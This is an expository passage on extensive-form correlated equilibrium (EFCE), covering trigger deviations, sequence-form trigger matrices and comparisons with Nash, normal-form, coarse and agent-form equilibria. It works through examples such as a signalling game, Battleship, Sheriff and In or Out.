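For a fixed trigger and continuation, the trigger gain is linear in μ. This explains the range of equilibria in the version where the two types' advice differs with probability q. The bad student's gain from switching signals is 3q − 1.5 for each signal, and the professor's gain from refusing when he reads "accept" is 0.5 − 1.5q. Neither gain is positive exactly when 1/3 ≤ q ≤ 1/2, the same limits as before.

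The formula also accounts for advice that no player reads when everyone obeys. In the version where the mediator changes the professor's unread "refuse" to "accept", a bad student who hears "X" has her Dev rise from 0.75 to 1.5, while her Obey stays at 0.75. The trigger gain is then 0.75, so the distribution fails the test.

### Why one trigger at a time is enough

A distribution over reduced strategies is an EFCE if and only if no trigger deviation has a positive gain. The "only if" direction is immediate, because a trigger deviation is one of the rules that a player may use in the extended game. If it has a positive gain, obedience is not a Nash equilibrium of that game.

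The other half has to deal with rules that disobey in many places. Take any pure rule for player i, and suppose she has obeyed so far, has reached I and hears a. She remembers her earlier advice, but she followed all of it, so it consists of her own earlier moves, which I already determines under perfect recall. The pair (I, a) therefore contains everything she knows, so her rule must either always obey at this point or always disobey in the same way.

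If she disobeys, her reduced strategy contains no further advice for her, so her later actions can depend only on the information set she has reached. Her behaviour after disobeying at (I, a) is therefore a fixed continuation strategy τ(I, a).

Now make a list L of all the triggers at which the rule disobeys. Cross out any trigger that lies further along the same sequence as another one on the list, since a player who has already disobeyed cannot arrive there obediently. Consider a single run of the game, with one profile from the mediator and one outcome for each chance move. At most one trigger on the list can occur in it:

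1. If no trigger on the list occurs, the rule leads to the same leaf as obedience, and the gain is zero.
2. If (I, a) occurs, the rule leads to the same leaf as the trigger deviation with trigger (I, a) and continuation τ(I, a). The deviations for the other triggers on the list change nothing in this run.

Averaging over all runs gives

gain of the rule = Σ trigger gain of (I, a) with continuation τ(I, a), over all (I, a) in L.

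If no trigger gain is positive, the sum cannot be positive. A random rule is an average of pure rules, so it can't do better than the best of them.

We can check this in the signalling game. A professor who refuses everyone disobeys at two triggers, "accept" at X and "accept" at Y, with a gain of −0.25 at each. These gains sum to −0.5, which lowers his payoff from 6.5 to 6, the payoff from refusing everyone. If he accepts everyone, he disobeys at the two "refuse" triggers. Those gains sum to −1.5, which lowers his payoff to 5, the same as 10 × 1/2.

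Gordon and colleagues' original definition allows a deviation to have a set of triggers, none of which may come after another. Dudík and Gordon, and later Farina and colleagues, use one trigger at a time. The choice makes no difference for an exact equilibrium, because the gain from each trigger is zero or negative, and so is their sum. In an approximate equilibrium, the individual gains can be small but positive and add up, so the choice matters.

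The proof also shows that some of the conditions are redundant. If a continuation strategy starts by playing the recommended action a and departs from the advice only later, its gain is the sum of the gains at the one or more later triggers where it first disobeys. So it is enough to check the continuations that disobey immediately.

### The role of the mediator's silence

The argument relies on the mediator giving no further advice to a player who disobeys. With full strategies, which specify a move at every information set, the trigger test can miss a profitable deviation.

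In the example tree, suppose Player 1 gets 2 whenever she opens with action 1. If she opens with action 2, she gets 3 when she answers left with 7 or right with 8, and 0 otherwise. Player 2 gets 0 at every leaf. The mediator always recommends 1 at A. He tosses a coin to choose Player 2's reply at S, and includes the matching move at D, 7 or 8, in Player 1's full strategy.

If Player 1 opens with 2 and plays a fixed move at D, she averages 1.5, which is less than 2, so no trigger gain is positive. But if she opens with 2 and then reads the advice at D, she matches Player 2 every time and gets 3. This distribution is therefore not an EFCE under the 2008 definition with full strategies, but it becomes one if the mediator deletes the recommended move at D.

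Celli and colleagues, who use full strategies, therefore make silence part of the rules. Farina and colleagues draw reduced strategies to begin with.

### The trigger map

A trigger deviation can also be treated as an operation that turns the reduced strategy the mediator has drawn for player i into the one she carries out. If the drawn strategy contains the trigger, the operation replaces everything from I onward with the continuation and keeps the rest. Otherwise, it leaves the strategy unchanged.

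The trigger (A, 1) with continuation 2-7 changes the plans 1-3-5, 1-3-6, 1-4-5 and 1-4-6 to 2-7, and leaves 2-7 and 2-8 unchanged. The trigger (B, 3) with continuation 4 changes the plan 1-3-5 to 1-4-5. The move at C stays the same because C does not come after B.

This operation looks like an "if … then" instruction, which a matrix cannot generally carry out. Farina and colleagues show that a matrix does work here if the plans are sequence-form vectors. Their matrix for the trigger (A, 1) with continuation 2-7 is as follows, with dots in place of zeros:

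```
       ∅  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
  ∅    1  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·
  1    ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·
  2    ·  1  1  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·
  3    ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·
  4    ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·
  5    ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·
  6    ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·
  7    ·  1  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  1  ·
  8    ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  1
```

Each column belongs to a sequence in the old plan and each row to a sequence in the new one. The columns follow a simple pattern:

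- A sequence that does not go through the trigger (here ∅, 2, 7 and 8) has a single 1 on the diagonal, so its entry carries over.
- The trigger's own column contains the continuation strategy, here a 1 in the rows for 2 and 7.
- A sequence that extends the trigger (here 3, 4, 5 and 6) has only zeros in its column, so the matrix discards its entry.

Written out for a general trigger (I, a), a sequence σ gets the new entry

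q′(σ) = keep(σ) × q(σ) + q(I, a) × τ(σ).

Here keep(σ) is 0 if σ goes through (I, a) and 1 otherwise, and τ(σ) is the continuation's entry for σ, or 0 if σ does not pass through I. If the plan does not contain the trigger, q(I, a) is 0, so the matrix adds nothing. The entries it discards were already 0, because a plan that does not play a at I cannot make any move that depends on it. If the plan contains the trigger, q(I, a) is 1, so the matrix adds the whole continuation. The plan's entries for the other actions at I were already 0, so nothing else from I onward needs deleting.

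Since the map is linear, it works on mixed strategies too. Applied to the vector for Player 1 from the opening section, it gives:

| Sequence | ∅ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Half the time, Player 1 would have opened with 1, and she now plays 2-7 instead. The other half of the time, she plays 2-8 as before. The new entries satisfy the flow equations, since 0.50 + 0.50 = q′(2) = 1.

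With M for the matrix of a trigger deviation, the EFCE condition takes the same form as Aumann's:

Σ μ(π) × [Uᵢ(Mπᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0

for every player i and every such matrix M. Algorithms that learn an EFCE by keeping trigger regret low search over these matrices.

The matrices also make the proof by first disobedience easy to see. To disobey at several triggers, start with the identity matrix, which stands for obedience, and add M − identity for each trigger on the list. The changes add up, and therefore so do the gains. Gordon and colleagues give a small example that covers every combination at once. A player first chooses between "out" and "in", and after going in she chooses "left" or "right". With the empty sequence left out, her deviations are the matrices of the form

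```
          out     in      left       right
  out     1−a     d       0          0
  in      a       1−d     0          0
  left    b       0       1−d−e      f
  right   c       0       e          1−d−f
```

with b + c = a, d + e ≤ 1, d + f ≤ 1 and no parameter below 0 or above 1. A player who hears "out" goes in with probability a, then turns left with probability b and right with probability c (both measured from the start). Hearing "in" makes her stay out with probability d. The numbers e and f are the probabilities that she is set to switch on hearing "left" or "right". Setting a, b and d to 1 and the rest to 0 produces a player who does the opposite of her opening advice, going in and left when she hears "out" and staying out when she hears "in".

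Not every linear map that turns strategies into strategies is available to a player in an EFCE. In the example tree, one such map sets q′(5) = q(3) and q′(6) = q(4) and keeps everything else. The result always satisfies the flow equations. But to carry it out, Player 1 would have to choose her move at C according to the advice for B, which she never reads when play goes to C. Gordon and colleagues prove that protection against all linear maps is in general a stronger requirement than protection against trigger deviations.

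### How many triggers there are

Each nonempty sequence of a player is one trigger. Player 1 has eight in the example tree, with these continuations that disobey at once:

| Trigger | Continuations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| (A, 1) | 2-7, 2-8 | 2 |
| (A, 2) | 1-3-5, 1-3-6, 1-4-5, 1-4-6 | 4 |
| (B, 3), (B, 4) | the other action at B | 2 |
| (C, 5), (C, 6) | the other action at C | 2 |
| (D, 7), (D, 8) | the other action at D | 2 |

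This gives the 12 comparisons mentioned at the start, whereas an NFCE requires 30. Player 2 needs 4 instead of 12. The gap is much larger with parallel infosets. If a player looks at one of k cards and then bets or folds, each trigger has only one alternative action, so there are 2k comparisons. With 20 cards, 40 comparisons replace about 1.1 trillion swaps of whole strategies.

In longer games, the number of triggers grows in proportion to the size of the game tree, but the number of continuations can grow much faster. Dudík and Gordon's example is a version of Indian poker, in which three players each hold a card against their forehead and see everyone's card except their own. With a deck of eight cards and one round of betting, the players have 1,344 triggers in total. Combining these with all possible continuations gives up to 10⁷⁰ deviations, and the mediator has about 10¹⁶⁸ strategy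 profiles to choose from.

Fortunately, nobody has to list the continuations. Once the trigger is fixed, the other players' behaviour no longer depends on anything player i does, and finding her best continuation is an ordinary planning problem for one person. Give each leaf z after I the weight w(z) = uᵢ(z) × c(z) × μ(I, a, z). Working backwards from the leaves, the best total from an infoset J onward is

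V(J) = the largest value, over actions b at J, of [Σ w(z) + Σ V(K)].

The first sum covers the leaves that player i can reach after b without moving again, and the second covers the infosets K where she might make her next move. The largest possible Dev for the trigger is V(I), and subtracting Obey gives the largest trigger gain. This works because, under perfect recall, the infosets that follow b are separate branches, so she can optimise each one on its own. For the trigger (A, 2), for example, Player 1 can pick the better action at B and at C without comparing all four combinations. With ten such infosets after her opening move instead of two, she would make ten choices instead of comparing 1,024 plans.

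This method still needs the numbers μ(I, a, z), and a distribution over 10¹⁶⁸ profiles is too large to write down. Dudík and Gordon replace it with a sample of profiles and use the sample to build a tree in which a player follows the sampled advice and can leave it at any point to play her best response. A single backward pass through this tree finds the best trigger deviation in time proportional to the tree's size.

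## How it differs from Nash and normal-form correlated equilibrium

Every Nash equilibrium is also an NFCE, and every NFCE is also an EFCE, as von Stengel and Forges showed when they defined EFCE. A player who knows less about the mediator's draw has fewer ways to profit from disobeying, so more distributions qualify as equilibria. Both inclusions can be strict. In the signalling game, the professor never accepts anyone in an NFCE but can in an EFCE.

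### The two inclusions

Suppose the mediator draws each player's plan independently from a Nash equilibrium. A player then learns nothing about the others from her recommendation, and every plan she might be recommended is a best response to their strategies, since otherwise she could raise her payoff by replacing it. The distribution is therefore an NFCE.

Let μ be an NFCE. In an EFCE, a player can react only to the recommendations she has read so far. A player who knows her whole plan can do the same by ignoring the recommendations she would not yet have read. She can therefore use any EFCE deviation rule δᵢ, which replaces each plan σᵢ with some plan δᵢ(σᵢ). The NFCE condition gives one inequality for each such replacement, and adding these up over all plans σᵢ gives the EFCE condition for δᵢ.

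In the example tree, a player who knew her whole plan could imitate the deviation with trigger (A, 1) and continuation 2-7 by swapping each of the plans 1-3-5, 1-3-6, 1-4-5 and 1-4-6 for 2-7. The trigger gain is the sum of the gains from these four swaps. An NFCE requires each of these gains to be zero or negative, while an EFCE requires this only of their sum, so one swap may be profitable if the others together lose at least as much.

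Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium and therefore an EFCE. The best value of any objective, such as the sum of payoffs, never decreases from Nash to NFCE to EFCE, and the worst value never increases.

In Chicken, the mediator gives the drivers a higher total payoff than any Nash equilibrium does, so the first inclusion can be strict. NFCE and EFCE coincide in Chicken, though, because each driver has a single infoset and a whole plan is therefore a single move.

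In two-player zero-sum games, such as two-player poker, all three concepts lead to the same payoffs. If the game has value v, Player 1 has a strategy that guarantees her at least v on average, and Player 2 has one that guarantees him at least −v. Either player can ignore the mediator and play that strategy, so following the mediator in an EFCE must give each of them at least the guaranteed amount. Their payoffs add up to zero, so they get exactly v and −v. A mediator can therefore improve the players' payoffs only in games where they have some interest in common.

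### Why the professor refuses everyone in an NFCE

In the signalling game, write the student's plan as two letters, first her signal if she is good and then her signal if she is bad. Write the professor's plan as his response to X followed by his response to Y, with A for accept and R for refuse. Averaging over the student's type gives these payoffs, with the student's first:

| | AA | AR | RA | RR |
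|---|---|---|---|---|
| **XX** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| **XY** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 | 3, 3 | 0, 6 |
| **YX** | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 2, 8 | 0, 6 |
| **YY** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |

Let μ be any NFCE of this game. The incentive inequalities rule out every column except the last:

1. A professor who hears AA gains 1 by switching to RR, whatever the student's plan is. So μ puts no probability on AA.
2. A student who hears XY and switches to XX gains 3 against AR and loses 3 against RA, so μ(XY, AR) ≤ μ(XY, RA). If she switches to YY instead, she gains 2 against RA and loses 2 against AR, so μ(XY, RA) ≤ μ(XY, AR). The two probabilities are therefore equal. Call them both u. By the same argument, μ(YX, AR) and μ(YX, RA) are equal. Call them both v.
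3. A professor who hears AR can switch to RR, which requires μ(XX, AR) − 2u + 3v ≤ 0. A professor who hears RA can switch to RR too, which requires μ(YY, RA) + 3u − 2v ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives μ(XX, AR) + μ(YY, RA) + u + v ≤ 0. Probabilities cannot be negative, so all four terms are zero.
4. A student who hears XX and switches to YY gains 5 against RA and loses 5 against AR. Since μ(XX, AR) is zero, μ(XX, RA) must be zero as well. Exchanging the letters shows that μ(YY, AR) is zero.

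Only RR is left, so the professor always refuses and the payoffs are (0, 6).

A student who reads her whole plan has the same information about the professor whether she turns out to be good or bad, and both types want him to accept. He therefore accepts both types with the same probability a. His payoff is 6 + 2a − 3a = 6 − a, and he can get 6 by refusing everyone, so a must be zero.

The EFCE from the signalling game gives the student 3.5 and the professor 6.5. It puts probability 1/4 on each of the profiles (XX, AR), (XY, AR), (YX, RA) and (YY, RA). Suppose the mediator now shows the student her whole plan at the start. If she reads XY, she knows that the professor will accept her if she sends X. Sending X when she is bad as well as when she is good raises her expected payoff under that profile from 2 to 5, which adds 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 to her payoff over the whole game. If she reads YX, she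 can gain another 0.75 by always sending Y. Together, these gains raise her payoff from 3.5 to 5. The professor's payoff falls from 6.5 to 5, and the professor would do better to go back to refusing everyone.

Sealed advice removes this gain because a bad student who hears "Y" can't tell whether the plan is XY or YY. Sending X instead gains 0.75 if the plan is XY and loses 0.75 if it is YY, so the trigger gain is zero.

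Let a be the probability that the professor accepts a good student and b the probability that he accepts a bad one. The student then gets 2a + 3b and the professor 6 + 2a − 3b. In an EFCE, two kinds of deviation limit a and b. The professor can refuse everyone and get 6, so b is at most 2a/3. A bad student can always send X or always send Y, so b is at least the probability that the professor's plan accepts X, and at least the probability that it accepts Y. These two probabilities add up to at least a, because the professor accepts a good student only if his plan accepts at least one signal, so b is at least a/2. The possible payoffs therefore form a triangle with corners (0, 6), (4, 6) and (3.5, 6.5), and the equilibria already described reach all three. Nash equilibria and NFCEs reach only (0, 6), which gives each player's lowest payoff in the triangle.

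### Randomness, knowledge and convexity

| | Nash equilibrium | NFCE | EFCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is random | Each player's plan, independently of the others | One joint draw of everyone's plans | One joint draw of everyone's plans |
| What a player knows about the draw when she moves | Her own plan, which carries no news about the others | Her whole plan, which may carry news about the others | Her recommended moves up to this infoset |
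| What she has after disobeying | Her own plan, as before | The rest of her recommended plan, still informative | No further advice |
| Set of equilibria | Not convex in general | Convex polytope | Convex polytope |

An EFCE mediator has two advantages over an NFCE mediator. Players know less when they decide whether to obey, and a player who disobeys receives no further advice.

Each trigger gain is linear in μ, so it cannot be positive under a mixture of two EFCEs. The set of EFCEs is therefore convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. It is also a polytope, because there are finitely many triggers and pure continuations. *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm, 2019) proves that the set of EFCE payoffs is a polytope too.

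Nash equilibria lack this property because players' strategies are independent in each equilibrium but usually correlated in a mixture of equilibria. In Chicken, a fair coin can decide which driver swerves and which drives on. Either outcome is a Nash equilibrium, but the mixture is not, since each driver's move reveals the other's. The mixture gives each driver an expected payoff of 4.5, and no Nash equilibrium produces that pair of payoffs. It is an NFCE, and therefore an EFCE.

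### Battleship

*Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* introduced two games for testing how much a mediator can achieve over several moves. In its version of Battleship, each player secretly places ships on their own grid. The players then take turns firing at squares on each other's grids, starting with Player 1, and learn whether each shot was a hit. The game ends when one player has no ships left or both have used all their shots. A player's payoff is the total value of the ships they sink, minus the total value of the ships they lose multiplied by a loss multiplier of at least 1. When the multiplier is above 1, players care more about keeping their own ships than about sinking their opponent's.

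The smallest interesting case has three squares in a row, one ship of one square for each player, two shots each and a multiplier of 2. Sinking the other ship is worth 1 and losing your own costs 2, so the sum of payoffs is −1 if a ship sinks and 0 if none does. In the best Nash equilibrium, measured by the sum of payoffs, both players place their ships and fire at random. The best EFCE is more peaceful:

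| | Player 1 sinks a ship | Player 2 sinks a ship | No ship sinks | Payoffs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Nash equilibrium | 5/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 | −1/9, −7/9 | −8/9 |
| Best EFCE | 4/9 | 5/18 | 5/18 | −1/9, −11/18 | −13/18 |

The mediator achieves this by telling players to miss on purpose. When everyone obeys, the EFCE works as follows:

1. The mediator picks a square for each ship at random.
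2. Player 1's first shot hits with probability 2/27.
3. If it misses, Player 2 deliberately fires at an empty square.
4. Player 1's second shot hits with probability 2/5.
5. If it misses, Player 2's last shot hits with probability 1/2.

The probability that both ships survive is 25/27 × 3/5 × 1/2 = 5/18.

Player 1's second shot is the most surprising of these, because the mediator recommends the less likely of the two remaining squares. That square hides Player 2's ship with probability 2/5, and the other hides it with probability 3/5. If Player 1 obeys and misses, Player 2 has to guess between two squares, so her expected payoff is 2/5 − 3/5 × 1/2 × 2 = −1/5. If she fires at the likelier square and misses, Player 2's sealed advice is to fire at the square where the mediator told her to put her ship, so she loses it. Her expected payoff is then also 3/5 − 2/5 × 2 = −1/5. If the recommended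 square hid the ship with any lower probability, she would disobey.

The mediator can carry out this threat without watching the game. Player 2 sees where each shot lands, so different shots take him to different infosets, each with its own envelope. The advice that reveals the location of Player 1's ship is in an envelope that he opens only if she fires at a square other than the one recommended.

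The probability 2/27 has a similar explanation. Player 1 can always ignore the mediator, place her ship and fire at random, and expect a payoff of at least −1/9. If her first shot misses, she expects −1/5, so that shot has to hit with probability 2/27 to bring her expected payoff up to 2/27 − 25/27 × 1/5 = −1/9. She gets the same expected payoff as in the Nash equilibrium, and the whole improvement goes to Player 2.

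Raising the loss multiplier makes exposure more harmful to a player, so the mediator can recommend deliberate misses more often. As the multiplier grows, the probability that both ships survive approaches 1/3, while in the best Nash equilibrium it stays at 1/9. With a multiplier of 1, the game is zero-sum and no mediator can change the payoffs.

### Sheriff

The other test game is a simplified version of the board game Sheriff of Nottingham. A Smuggler secretly loads some number of illegal items, up to a limit. The players then bargain for a fixed number of rounds. In each round the Smuggler offers a bribe and the Sheriff says yes or no, but only the last round counts. With an item value of 5, a fine of 1 per item and a compensation of 1 for a false alarm, the game ends in one of three ways:

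| Outcome | Smuggler | Sheriff |
|---|---|---|
| Sheriff accepts the last bribe | 5 per item, minus the bribe | The bribe |
| Sheriff inspects and finds items | −1 per item | 1 per item |
| Sheriff inspects an empty cargo | 1 | −1 |

When the largest possible bribe is 2, the EFCE with the highest sum of payoffs gives the Smuggler and the Sheriff:

| Bargaining | Limit of 1 item | Limit of 2 items | Limit of 5 items | Limit of 10 items |
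|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 3 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 2.28 and 1.26 | 1.76 and 0.93 |
| Two rounds | 3 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 7.26 and 1.82 |
| Three rounds | 3 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 |

The payoffs (8, 2) correspond to two items and a bribe of 2. Smuggling more would create more value, but the Sheriff collects 1 per item by inspecting, so he prefers inspecting to a bribe of 2 if he expects more than two items.

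With one round of bargaining, raising the limit on how many items the Smuggler can load hurts both players. A Smuggler who can load five items would load five instead of two, offer the same bribe and keep 23 instead of 8 after paying it. The Sheriff anticipates this and inspects more often.

Extra rounds solve the problem, even though the bribes in them don't directly affect anyone's payoff, because the mediator can use the early bribes as a passcode. The mediator picks a random number from 0 to 2, seals it as the Smuggler's recommended first bribe, and tells the Sheriff to inspect if the first bribe is any other number. The Smuggler reads the number only after loading the recommended cargo. If he loads anything else, he gets no more advice and has to guess the number.

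A short calculation explains most of the table. If the mediator always recommends two items, an obedient Smuggler gets a payoff of 8. With two rounds there are three possible passcodes, so a disobedient Smuggler has a one-in-three chance of guessing the right one.

- If he loads five items, he expects 1/3 × 23 − 2/3 × 5 ≈ 4.3, so he is better off obeying.
- If he loads ten, he expects 1/3 × 48 − 2/3 × 10 ≈ 9.3, so this plan fails and the players have to settle for less.
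- With three rounds there are nine passcodes. Loading ten items then yields 1/9 × 48 − 8/9 × 10 ≈ −3.6, and the plan works again.

The recommended load can vary. In one optimal EFCE for the game with a three-item limit and two rounds, the Smuggler loads either one or three items with equal probability, which also averages two.

An NFCE mediator cannot use passcodes like this, because the Smuggler would receive the passcode together with the rest of his plan. He could then load as much as he liked and still offer the right first bribe.

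### How much more a stronger mediator could get

In an EFCE, players can read each recommendation before deciding whether to follow it. In the coarse versions, they must decide before reading it, either at each infoset (EFCCE) or once for the whole game (NFCCE). Farina and colleagues computed the highest sum of payoffs under each concept in Sheriff. *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2022) does the same for a ride-sharing game, in which two drivers move around a road network and earn points by reaching customers, and a company can recommend routes but not enforce them.

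| Game | EFCE | EFCCE | NFCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff, limit of 10 items, 2 rounds | 9.078 | 9.565 | 13.64 |
| Sheriff, limit of 10 items, 3 rounds | 10 | 10 | 13.64 |
| Ride-sharing, time horizon of 2 | 7.176 | 7.176 | 7.188 |
| Ride-sharing, same map, time horizon of 3 | 10.791 | 10.820 | 10.961 |

Letting players see their recommendations before deciding whether to follow them lowers the highest total payoff by an amount that depends heavily on the game. Making players commit at the start would raise that total by half in the first row of the table and by less than 2 per cent in the last. Two concepts can have the same highest total and still differ in the other payoffs they allow. Zhang and colleagues found that the three concepts' payoff sets differed in most of the games they plotted.

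### What if players can open the envelopes early?

The EFCE's advantage over the NFCE depends entirely on players being unable to read each recommendation before they reach the infoset it applies to. This assumption may look artificial, as if it were added to get a better answer.

However, every game tree with hidden information already makes assumptions of this kind. A poker tree assumes that players don't peek at each other's cards, and a Battleship tree assumes that they don't peek at each other's grids. If they could, the infosets would be wrong, and so would any Nash equilibrium computed from them. A sealed recommendation is likewise a fact that a player learns only at a certain point in the game.

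This reply shows that the assumption is familiar, but not that it holds in a given application. The infosets of the original game describe restrictions that exist anyway, but somebody has to create the restrictions that keep the advice hidden. If players can read all their advice at the start, the NFCE is the right concept, and the professor in the signalling game again refuses everyone.

The arrangement survives if the leak is small. Suppose a bad student reads the good type's advice with probability ℓ and copies it, and otherwise follows her own. The professor then accepts her with probability ℓ + (1 − ℓ)/2 = (1 + ℓ)/2. When he reads "accept", the probability that the student is good is 2/(3 + ℓ), so accepting gives him an expected payoff of 20/(3 + ℓ). This is at least the 6 he gets from refusing as long as ℓ is no more than 1/3.

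## Other correlated equilibria, sorted by the deviations they rule out

An EFCE protects against a player who reads her advice at one infoset, decides to disobey, and plays the rest of the game on her own. Other concepts change what she knows when she decides, or what she may change afterwards:

| Concept | What the player has read when she decides | What she may change |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-form correlated (NFCE) | Her whole plan | The whole plan |
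| Normal-form coarse (NFCCE) | Nothing | The whole plan |
| Extensive-form correlated (EFCE) | Her advice up to and including this infoset | All her moves from here on |
| Extensive-form coarse (EFCCE) | Her advice before this infoset | All her moves from here on |
| Agent-form correlated (AFCE) | Her advice up to and including this infoset | This move only |
| Agent-form coarse (AFCCE) | Her advice before this infoset | This move only |

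### Deciding before reading the advice

In an EFCCE, which Farina and colleagues introduced in 2019, a player who reaches an infoset chooses whether to commit to the recommended move before she sees it. If she declines, she gets no more recommendations and follows a continuation strategy of her own. In *Efficient Decentralized Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Coarse Correlated Equilibrium*, Farina, Celli and Sandholm (2021) specify that when she makes this choice, she knows the mediator's distribution and her past recommendations.

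Declining at an infoset I is like a trigger deviation that goes off whatever the advice at I is. Its gain is therefore a sum of trigger gains that share one continuation τ:

coarse gain at I = Σ trigger gain of (I, a) with continuation τ, over all actions a at I.

In an EFCE, no player can expect to gain by deviating after any piece of advice, so every EFCE is an EFCCE. An EFCCE may not be an EFCE, because an expected gain from deviating after one piece of advice can be offset by an expected loss from deviating after another.

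In an NFCCE, the player makes this choice once, before play. The condition is

Σ μ(π) × [Uᵢ(τ, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0

for every player i and every fixed plan τ. Declining at the start amounts to declining at every infoset where she might make her first move. The gains add up again, so every EFCCE is an NFCCE.

The signalling game shows how much the timing can matter. An EFCCE allows exactly the same payoffs there as an EFCE. The limits on those payoffs come from two deviations, in which the professor refuses everyone or the bad student always sends the same signal, and a player can make either one without reading any advice first.

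An NFCCE allows more outcomes than an EFCE because the student commits before she learns her type. Suppose again that the advice for the two types differs with probability q, which gives the student 5 − 3q and the professor 5 + 3q. A student who ignores the mediator and always sends X gets 2.5, so she is willing to commit as long as q is at most 5/6. At q = 5/6 the professor gets 7.5, compared with at most 6.5 in an EFCE. The professor then accepts a bad student only one time in six. A bad student could raise this to five in six by switching signals, but she has already committed when she learns her type.

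Battleship has a similar gap. On four boards that Farina and colleagues tested, the highest sum of payoffs ranged from −2.1 to −1.27 under both EFCE and EFCCE. Under NFCCE it was 0 on every board, so no ship sank. But NFCCE requires a way to make the players' commitment binding, since they will often regret it once they read their advice.

### Changing a single move

The agent form of a game assigns each infoset to a separate agent, and all of a player's agents share her payoff. In an agent-form correlated equilibrium (AFCE), no agent can gain by changing its own move while everyone else, including the player's other agents, follows the mediator. The mediator has to draw full strategies, because a changed move can lead to infosets where a reduced strategy specifies no move.

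This protects against much less than it may seem to. Von Stengel and Forges give a one-player example, which *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues, 2020) calls In or Out. The player chooses In or Out, and if she chooses In, she chooses again. She gets 1 for choosing In twice and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the mediator recommends "Out, Out". If the player changes only her first move, she reaches the second infoset, follows the advice to go out and gets 0. Changing only her second move has no effect, because she never reaches that infoset. "Out, Out" is therefore an AFCE, even though the player has no opponents and could get 1 by playing In at both infosets. It is not an EFCE, because a trigger deviation at the first "Out" can change both moves to In.

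### How the concepts nest

Cheval and colleagues give this diagram, in which the vertical signs mean that the upper concept implies the lower one:

```
Nash  ⊂  NFCE  ⊂  EFCE  ⊂  EFCCE  ⊂  NFCCE
                   ∩         ∩
                  AFCE  ⊂  AFCCE
```

There is no sign between NFCCE and AFCE. Celli, Coniglio and Gatti had claimed in 2019 that every NFCCE is an AFCE, and Cheval and colleagues refute this with a small game. Two players choose among d, s and ℓ without seeing each other's choice. If either chooses d, the game ends with 2 for each. Otherwise the payoffs are:

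| | Player 2 plays s | Player 2 plays ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays s** | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays ℓ** | 1, 5 | 0, 0 |

The mediator tosses a fair coin to choose between (s, ℓ) and (ℓ, s), so each player expects 3. A player who ignores the mediator from the start expects 2 from d, 2.5 from s or 0.5 from ℓ, all less than 3, so the distribution is an NFCCE. But a player who reads "ℓ" expects 1 and can get 2 by switching to d. The trigger gain is 1/2 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, so the distribution is not an AFCE.

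The game In or Out shows the opposite case, so neither concept implies the other. In that game, "Out, Out" is an AFCE but not an NFCCE, because the player could gain by deciding on In at both infosets before the game starts.

The vertical inclusions depend on what a disobedient player hears. Morrill and colleagues show this with a two-player game. Player 1 first privately chooses normal or upgraded seats for both players, at no extra cost. The players then choose simultaneously between events X and Y, and both get 0 if they choose differently. With normal seats, Player 1 gets 2 at Y and 1 at X, and Player 2 gets the reverse. Upgraded seats add 1 to each of these payoffs.

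The mediator always recommends normal seats and tosses a coin to pick the event for both players, so Player 1 expects 1.5. With a trigger deviation, she can upgrade the seats but must fix an event in advance, which gives her at most 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. If her full strategy also names the right event after an upgrade, she can get 2.5 by changing only the seats and following the later advice. The distribution then has no profitable trigger deviations but is not an AFCE.

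Morrill and colleagues conclude that an EFCE need not be an AFCE. They define EFCE by trigger deviations, as they say most of the AI literature does. They also report von Stengel telling them in 2020 that players in an EFCE were meant to keep receiving advice whatever they had done before. Under that reading, this distribution is not an EFCE.

The disagreement does not affect which outcomes are possible. The mediator can always write "Y" into the plan for upgraded seats, which gives Player 1 no information. Upgrading and following the advice then gives her only 1.5, and an AFCE produces the same outcome.

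This repair does not always work for the coarse concepts. Suppose Player 2, who always gets 0, secretly picks 0, 1 or 2. Player 1 either stops and gets 0, or continues and names 1 or 2. If Player 2 picked 0, she gets 1 whatever she names. Otherwise she gets 10 for naming his number and 0 for naming the wrong one. Half the time, the mediator tells Player 2 to pick 0 and Player 1 to stop. The other half, the mediator picks 1 or 2 at random and tells both players the number.

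Player 1 expects 5 if she obeys. If she always goes on and gets no advice, she expects (1 + 5)/2 = 3, so this is an EFCCE under Farina and colleagues' definition. If she always goes on but still hears which number to name, she expects at least (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5, so it is not an AFCCE. That inclusion therefore requires a mediator who keeps advising players after they decline to commit.

### Returning to the advice after disobeying

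Morrill and colleagues compare the types of deviation to a driver with route recommendations:

- A causal deviation follows the route to some part of the city and ignores it for the rest of the trip. If the driver reads the advice at that point first, this is a trigger deviation. If not, it is the deviation in an EFCCE.
- An action deviation departs from the route at one intersection and then follows it again.
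- A counterfactual deviation ignores the route until the driver reaches a particular part of the city, and follows it from there.

Counterfactual deviations were introduced to describe what an existing learning algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization, protects against. The player picks a target infoset and makes every move needed to get there, whatever the mediator recommends on the way. She may also change her move at the target, and she obeys everywhere else. In the game with the seats, for example, she can always upgrade and then follow the advice about the event.

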